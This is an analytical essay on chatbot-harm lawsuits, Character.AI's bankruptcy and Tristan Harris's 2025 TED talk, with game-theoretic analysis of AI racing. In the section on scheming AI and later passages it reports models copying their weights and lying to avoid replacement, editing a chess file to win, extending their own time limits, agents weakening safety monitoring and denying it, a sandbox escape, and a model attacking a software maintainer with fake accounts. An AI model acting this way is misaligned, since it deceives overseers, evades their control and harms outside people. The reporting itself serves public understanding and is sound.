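In another case, a federal judge in Texas sent parents' claims against the same defendants to arbitration, a private process with no jury, in April 2025, according to MLex's *US judge grants Character, Google requests to arbitrate chatbot safety claims* (2025). One child's claims returned to court that October, after the arbitrator found the arbitration clause did not cover them, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family’s Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). Companies that can put such clauses in their terms of service have a good chance of avoiding the kind of ruling CHT wants.

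### Should AI companies be liable at all?

John McGinnis, a law professor at Northwestern University quoted by JURIST, objects to strict liability for AI because courts see the person a system harmed but not the many people it helped. Companies might then withhold systems that do more good than harm. This argument is weak for a romantic companion for 14-year-olds, whose benefits are at best uncertain, but much stronger for a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

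Causation is also harder to establish than the transcripts make it seem. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users discuss suicide with it each week. At the worldwide suicide rate of roughly nine per 100,000 people a year, about 70,000 of those 800 million users would die by suicide every year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have confided in it first. So a death that follows a conversation with a chatbot doesn't by itself show that the chatbot was responsible.

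The transcripts can still be strong evidence about an individual. If a chatbot talks someone out of asking their family for help, a jury can judge whether that contributed to the harm. Product liability law also requires a defect, so the company would not have to pay for every death among its users. It seems a reasonable way to deal with missing age checks and crisis warnings, but it is much less suited to deciding how warm or lifelike a chatbot's conversation should be.

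### What happened to Character.AI

In late October 2025 Character.AI said that by 25 November it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Matthew Bergman, one of the families' lawyers, told Bloomberg Government that he had not seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation (*Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Garcia said the restriction came too late.

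Garcia's suit probably contributed to the decision, but by then the company also faced other families' suits and an inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission. The day before the announcement, two senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The app had apparently remained dangerous well after she sued. Kentucky's attorney general alleges that in conversations from 2025 its chatbots encouraged users to harm themselves, according to *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026). Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour in October 2026, after the company had added safeguards.

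That same month Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The lawsuits were not the only cause. The company also blamed high development costs and owed more than $50 million, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

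Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a buyer called Smirks and Pangs has bid over $32 million for the app and plans to keep it running. Disney has bid $20 million for certain assets, including a licence to some of the company's intellectual property. The sale excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. A court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia have questioned it. Jones (2026) argues in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the court should pause the sale until it knows how the company built its models and whether the company had a right to the data.

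The bankruptcy shows a problem with relying on lawsuits to make AI safe. The threat of damages deters a company only if it expects to be able to pay them. By the time Garcia sued, Character.AI's founders had returned to Google, and Google had a licence to Character.AI's technology. Google could certainly have paid damages, but the settlement didn't decide whether it was liable.

### How much of what followed was CHT's doing?

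CHT says, fairly, that Garcia's case "paved the way" for the suits against OpenAI. CHT was an expert consultant on the launch of the first prominent one, according to its *Litigation Case Study* on OpenAI. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, filed that suit in California on 26 August 2025 and, like Garcia, claimed that the chatbot's design was defective. They asked for damages, age verification and parental controls, and for OpenAI to delete models built from minors' conversations without proper safeguards, according to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*.

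OpenAI denied in court that it had caused Adam's death and said ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation*, OpenAI promises to start with the facts and make its case respectfully.

More suits followed. The California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a 3 February order on coordinating the litigation, lists Raine's case alongside several others and includes lawyers from the Social Media Victims Law Center. The Florida Attorney General (2026) sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October. Both of Garcia's legal teams are therefore involved in the litigation against OpenAI, which is better evidence of a connection than the order of events.

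CHT says that seven states introduced bills on chatbots in 2025, and that these "directly" reflect a change in attitudes caused by the lawsuits. This claim is weaker, though it is largely true of California, where Steve Padilla, the state senator behind the law on companion chatbots, cited Sewell's death, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. Since January 2026 the law has required companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue over violations that injure them. For the other states, CHT offers little evidence beyond the fact that the bills came after the lawsuit.

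Even in California, much of the credit belongs to Garcia and her lawyers. CHT's research may well have improved the complaint, and the complaint's detailed description of the app's design helped persuade Conway to treat the app as a product. But nobody outside the legal team can tell which parts came from CHT, and the suit would probably have gone ahead without CHT's help.

Garcia (2025) testified to the Senate on 16 September 2025 beside other bereaved parents, and submitted her complaint and the company's motion to dismiss as exhibits. Within six weeks senators had introduced two relevant bills. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue over defects in them. CHT's proposed framework for AI liability also treats AI as a product. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors. More than a year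 later, on 30 November 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a legal duty of care on chatbot companies in place of voluntary commitments in *It's Time for Accountability* (2026).

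## What did the 2025 TED talk argue, and does the argument hold?

Harris argued that the world is racing towards an AI future that nobody wants, and that people could choose a different one if everybody saw the danger and knew that everybody else did too. He was right to take deceptive AI seriously, and that part of the talk looks better now than it did then. His argument is weak in assuming that shared clarity would lead to cooperation. Two companies can agree completely about a danger and still race if each doubts that the other will stop or expects to gain by carrying on alone.

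### The talk

Harris gave his talk, *Why AI Is Our Ultimate Test and Greatest Invitation*, on 9 April 2025, eight years after he had warned a TED audience about social media. He began by distinguishing the "possible", the good a technology could do, from the "probable", what its makers' incentives will most likely produce. He said the possible is enormous for AI because an advance in general intelligence speeds up both rocketry and biotechnology, while an advance in rocketry does nothing for biotechnology. He borrowed Dario Amodei's image of a country of geniuses in a data centre, and compared its million geniuses with the 50 or so Nobel-level scientists who worked on the Manhattan Project.

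The probable depends on who gets this power. Harris described two directions:

- "Let It Rip" means open-sourcing AI so that every business, laboratory and 16-year-old can use it. He expects this to end in chaos, with floods of deepfakes, more hacking and the biological dangers he had raised in the Senate.
- "Lock It Down" means leaving AI to a few supposedly safe companies or governments. He expects this to end in dystopia, and asked whom the audience would trust with a million times more power than anyone else.

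Harris wants a "narrow path" between the two, on which anyone who gains power over AI takes on matching responsibility. But any such path depends on people being able to control AI, which he said recent tests had made him doubt. Meanwhile, the companies were racing to AGI and taking shortcuts on safety. He called this "insane", and when he asked who in the room felt uncomfortable, almost everyone raised a hand.

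Harris argued that AI development continues on its current path because people believe it is inevitable. An engineer who thinks "if I don't build it, someone else will" builds it, and so helps to make the belief true. He asked people to call the alternative "difficult" instead, because a difficult thing is still worth attempting. He said that if people understood AI clearly, the rational choice would be to coordinate. As first steps, he proposed spreading common knowledge of the risks, restricting companion chatbots for children, making developers liable for harm, resisting mass surveillance and protecting whistleblowers. He called the steps on children and liability "uncontroversial", but the fight over Garcia's lawsuit shows that they are disputed.

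Harris made some of his claims stronger in *The Narrow Path*, an edited text of the talk. He wrote that OpenAI openly refuses to hold back dangerous capabilities unless other labs show restraint. In its safety framework of 15 April 2025, OpenAI said only that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That is still good evidence of competitive pressure. Harris's claim that whistleblowers "forfeit millions of dollars" was also a little out of date. Daniel Kokotajlo expected to lose his OpenAI shares when he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, but OpenAI dropped the threat in May 2024 after reporters exposed it.

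### Was he right to change his mind about scheming AI?

Harris told the audience he "used to be very skeptical" when friends in the field talked about AI scheming or lying. He gave three reasons for changing his mind, and each matches published research.

Harris's first claim was that models lie and try to copy themselves when told they will be replaced. In December 2024 Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception, gave several models a goal and planted documents saying that their developers planned to replace them. Some tried to copy their supposed weights to another server, and some then lied about it. His second claim was that models cheat at games. Palisade Research told models to beat a strong chess program, and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that recorded the position. His third was that a model changed its own code to run for longer. When experiments hit a time limit,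 Sakana AI's automated research system sometimes extended the limit instead of making the code faster.

These results show that models could deceive people and break rules to achieve a goal. Apollo designed its tests to find out whether models could scheme, and in some of them it told the model to pursue its goal at all costs. The Sakana case is less alarming than it sounds, since a programmer in a hurry might do the same. Harris went well beyond this evidence when he described "a million deceptive, power-seeking, and unstable geniuses".

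The incidents of 2026 are more worrying because they involved real systems. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. On 20 October the company described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of the agents falsely denied doing so, ABC News reported.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described another case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During a cybersecurity test in July, with internet access on and some safeguards off, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model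 attacked just as often. When asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful, so ignorance does little to explain its behavior.

Harris was therefore right to change his mind. "Power-seeking" still goes too far, because an agent can override a limit to finish a task without having power or survival as a goal. OpenAI said the cases it found through monitoring might be "benign" over-persistence, but admitted it had no satisfying explanation. The distinction matters more to researchers trying to fix the behavior than to people whose software an agent is attacking.

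### Does clarity make coordination rational?

In the edited text, Harris wrote that if "everyone knows that everyone knows" the path is insane, the rational choice is to coordinate. This argument relies on common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. On stage, he made the looser claim that everyone would believe the path was insane. The edited version is better because a lab that privately fears AI is not reassured by a rival that keeps the same fear to itself.

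He also argued that no law of physics would push AI into society if nobody on Earth wanted it. That's true, but a race can produce a result that none of the racers want, as he and Raskin had warned in *The AI Dilemma*.

An invented example with two labs shows what clarity can and cannot do. Each lab chooses whether to restrain itself or race. In each cell, the first number is Lab A's payoff and the second is Lab B's, and higher is better.

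| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A restrains | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Lab A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both labs do best if both restrain, but restraining alone is the worst result, so Lab A has to guess what Lab B will do. If Lab B restrains with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* to Lab A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is worth more only when *p* is above 2/3.

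If both labs know every number in the table, and each knows the other knows, the danger is already common knowledge. But if each expects the other to race, both will race and get 2 when they could have had 4. They lack confidence in each other. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow, makes this point about governments in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), arguing that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

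Now suppose that racing while the other lab holds back is worth 5, because the winner gets a decisive lead. Racing is then worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than 4*p* whatever *p* is. Lab A would race even if it were certain that Lab B would hold back, so more clarity or trust would not change its decision.

A penalty of 3, certain to fall on any lab that races, would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival does. Racing would then yield 2 against a restrained rival and −1 against another racer, while restraint would still yield 4 and 0. But if inspectors catch only half of the labs that race, the average penalty falls to 1.5, and restraint is better only when *p*, the probability that the rival shows restraint, is above 1/2.

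So Harris's conclusion follows in the first game, if there is enough trust, but not in the second. His reply, that clarity changes the payoffs, is reasonable. In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), he said that the race changes once each side fears everybody losing more than it fears losing to its rival. If a lab comes to believe that winning would be nearly as dangerous as losing, the payoff of 5 might drop to 3 or below, which would turn the second game into the first.

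The example of the lab heads is discouraging. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Each knew that the others had signed, yet their companies kept racing. Each may well think the danger is smaller if his own company wins, which would give him a reason to race even though he agrees that AI is dangerous.

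### The three precedents

Harris gave three examples of countries avoiding a future that had looked inevitable. All three were real successes, but he left out most of the mechanisms that made them work and some of what they failed to achieve.

| | What countries agreed | Who checks | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | A 1963 treaty against tests in the air, in space and under water | Each country, with its own sensors | Underground tests; France and China did not join |
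| Germline editing | No US-China treaty; each country has its own rules | National regulators and courts | Much laboratory research on embryos |
| Ozone layer | The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which cut and later phased out many ozone-destroying chemicals | Governments report their own figures and scientists measure the air | At first, some substitutes that warm the climate |

The test ban did a lot for public health but little to stop the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out more nuclear tests after 1963 than before, mostly underground, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled by 1986. The monitoring network that Harris praised belongs mainly to a second treaty, from 1996, which bans all nuclear tests. That treaty has never come into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

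Germline editing means making changes to human DNA that children inherit. On stage Harris said that "we've coordinated on that too", and in the edited text he claimed that the US and China had coordinated to prevent the research. Scientific academies from both countries did help organise a 2015 summit, whose organisers called it irresponsible to go ahead with births at that stage. But the binding rules are national. Congress stops the American drug regulator from considering trials, and a Chinese court jailed He Jiankui in 2019 after he announced the birth of edited twins. Countries also gave up little by holding back, because none was getting rich or powerful from edited babies.

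Harris's strongest precedent is the Montreal Protocol. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and rich members paid poorer ones to switch. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, which made it less costly to give up the old products. When scientists found in 2018 that emissions of one banned chemical were rising, they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The protocol therefore resembles the second game with a penalty and fairly good inspection. In AI, there is no obvious substitute for winning, and training runs leave no chemical trace in the atmosphere, although the largest data centres are hard to hide. Harris conceded that AI is "much harder to solve than these examples".

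### What governments and labs did in 2026

In March 2026, Harris joked on The Great Simplification (*TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript*) that he had shut CHT and gone surfing in Bali because American and Chinese researchers had shared their evidence of AI going rogue and their governments had signed an agreement.

A little of this has since happened. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September, while Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed to set up a safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In mid-November officials were still developing the channel and also planned to share good practice on testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence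 Incidents*.

Later that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

An alert channel could stop an accident from becoming a crisis, and comparing tests could give both governments the shared evidence Harris wants. But neither limits what anyone may build or makes racing less profitable.

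OpenAI has come closer to proposing a limit. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the thresholds could rise as safety methods improved. The Montreal Protocol worked because it had specific limits, a way to check compliance and consequences for violations. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

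Constantin also reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Evidently, a lab will unilaterally hold back for a while after a serious enough incident. But OpenAI itself argues for shared rules because cautious labs otherwise fall behind, so it would be unwise to count on many such pauses.

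### Objections

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the talk's underlying view of AI. In "AI as Normal Technology", published six days after the talk, they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because hospitals, factories and governments are slow to adopt new methods. They say people can control AI with ordinary measures such as audits, monitoring and limited permissions. They think competition affects safety differently in each industry, and point to self-driving cars, where careless companies lost out. They also think that trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands would make society more fragile.

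This argument is a useful corrective to the image of a "country of geniuses", because the geniuses would still have to run experiments and get permits. It is less reassuring about control, because OpenAI's agents weakened the monitoring meant to catch them, and one escaped during training, before slow-moving institutions such as hospitals had the chance to adopt it.

In The Great Simplification, Harris answered people who stress AI's benefits by arguing that the downsides can destroy the upsides, but the upsides cannot prevent the downsides. A cure for cancer, for example, does nothing to stop a rogue AI. He is right about that example, but the general rule is wrong because some upsides do help prevent harm. An AI that finds flaws in software can help people fix them before attackers exploit them, and better vaccines would reduce the danger from engineered viruses.

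The narrow path may also leave less room than Harris admits. An authority that can catch and punish a racing lab needs a lot of power, and that begins to look like "Lock It Down". But the authority wouldn't have to own the technology, just as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects reactors without having bombs of its own.

The most common-sense complaint is that the narrow path is vague. Almost nobody favours power without responsibility, and Harris wrote that people should coordinate on another path "even if we don't know what it is yet". A year later CHT offered a fuller answer. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap* sets out seven principles:

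1. Companies should build AI safely and transparently, with independent oversight.
2. They owe the public a duty of care.
3. They should design AI for human well-being and should not exploit emotional dependence.
4. AI should not automate away meaningful work.
5. Innovation should not cost people their rights, including control of their data.
6. Countries should agree on international limits.
7. No small group should hold most of the power over AI.

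In April 2026, policy staff at the Center for Humane Technology (CHT) presented the report in *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future* as a set of changes to norms, laws and product design. The report answers the charge of vagueness fairly well on the second principle, where CHT already had a framework for liability law and experience from Garcia's case. The sixth principle matters most to the talk's argument, but in its summary CHT asks for collaboration and adequate safeguards and doesn't set a threshold or name an inspector. The fourth is the hardest to reconcile with competition, because a company that refuses to automate can lose to one that does.

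### Spreading the message

If clarity is the remedy, Harris and CHT's policy work has to include publicity, and they have worked hard at it. In March 2026 CHT joined teachers' and actors' unions, Christian groups and other AI campaigners in signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) presented the signatories as a coalition of conservatives and progressives.

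Later that month *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrrell directed it, and Harris and Raskin appear in it. Roher, who was about to become a father, asks researchers, critics and company heads what kind of world his child will inherit. The Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc* page directs viewers to the Roadmap and to the Human Movement, a campaign meant to give ordinary people a say in decisions about AI.

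Critics mostly liked the film. On Rotten Tomatoes' *The AI Doc* page, 89% of 53 reviews are positive and audience approval is 87%. Tallerico, in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, welcomed its closing call for more people to talk about AI. FilmSpeak's *The AI Doc* review called it pragmatic but not deep enough. A harsher review on Sarah G Vincent Views said the film was more emotional than informative and left its interviewees' assumptions unchallenged. That is a serious fault in a film meant to give viewers clarity, because they need to know which of the frightening claims are well supported.

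In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown, which experts assessed in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Harris made his case on FOX News Radio's *Extra* (2026) and in TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026). He told TMZ that new evidence had frightened the chief executives, that pressure from the public and Congress could bring them together, and that other countries could force the US and China to act. This is a better theory than the one in the talk because it includes voters and legislators, who can impose the penalty that clarity alone does not.
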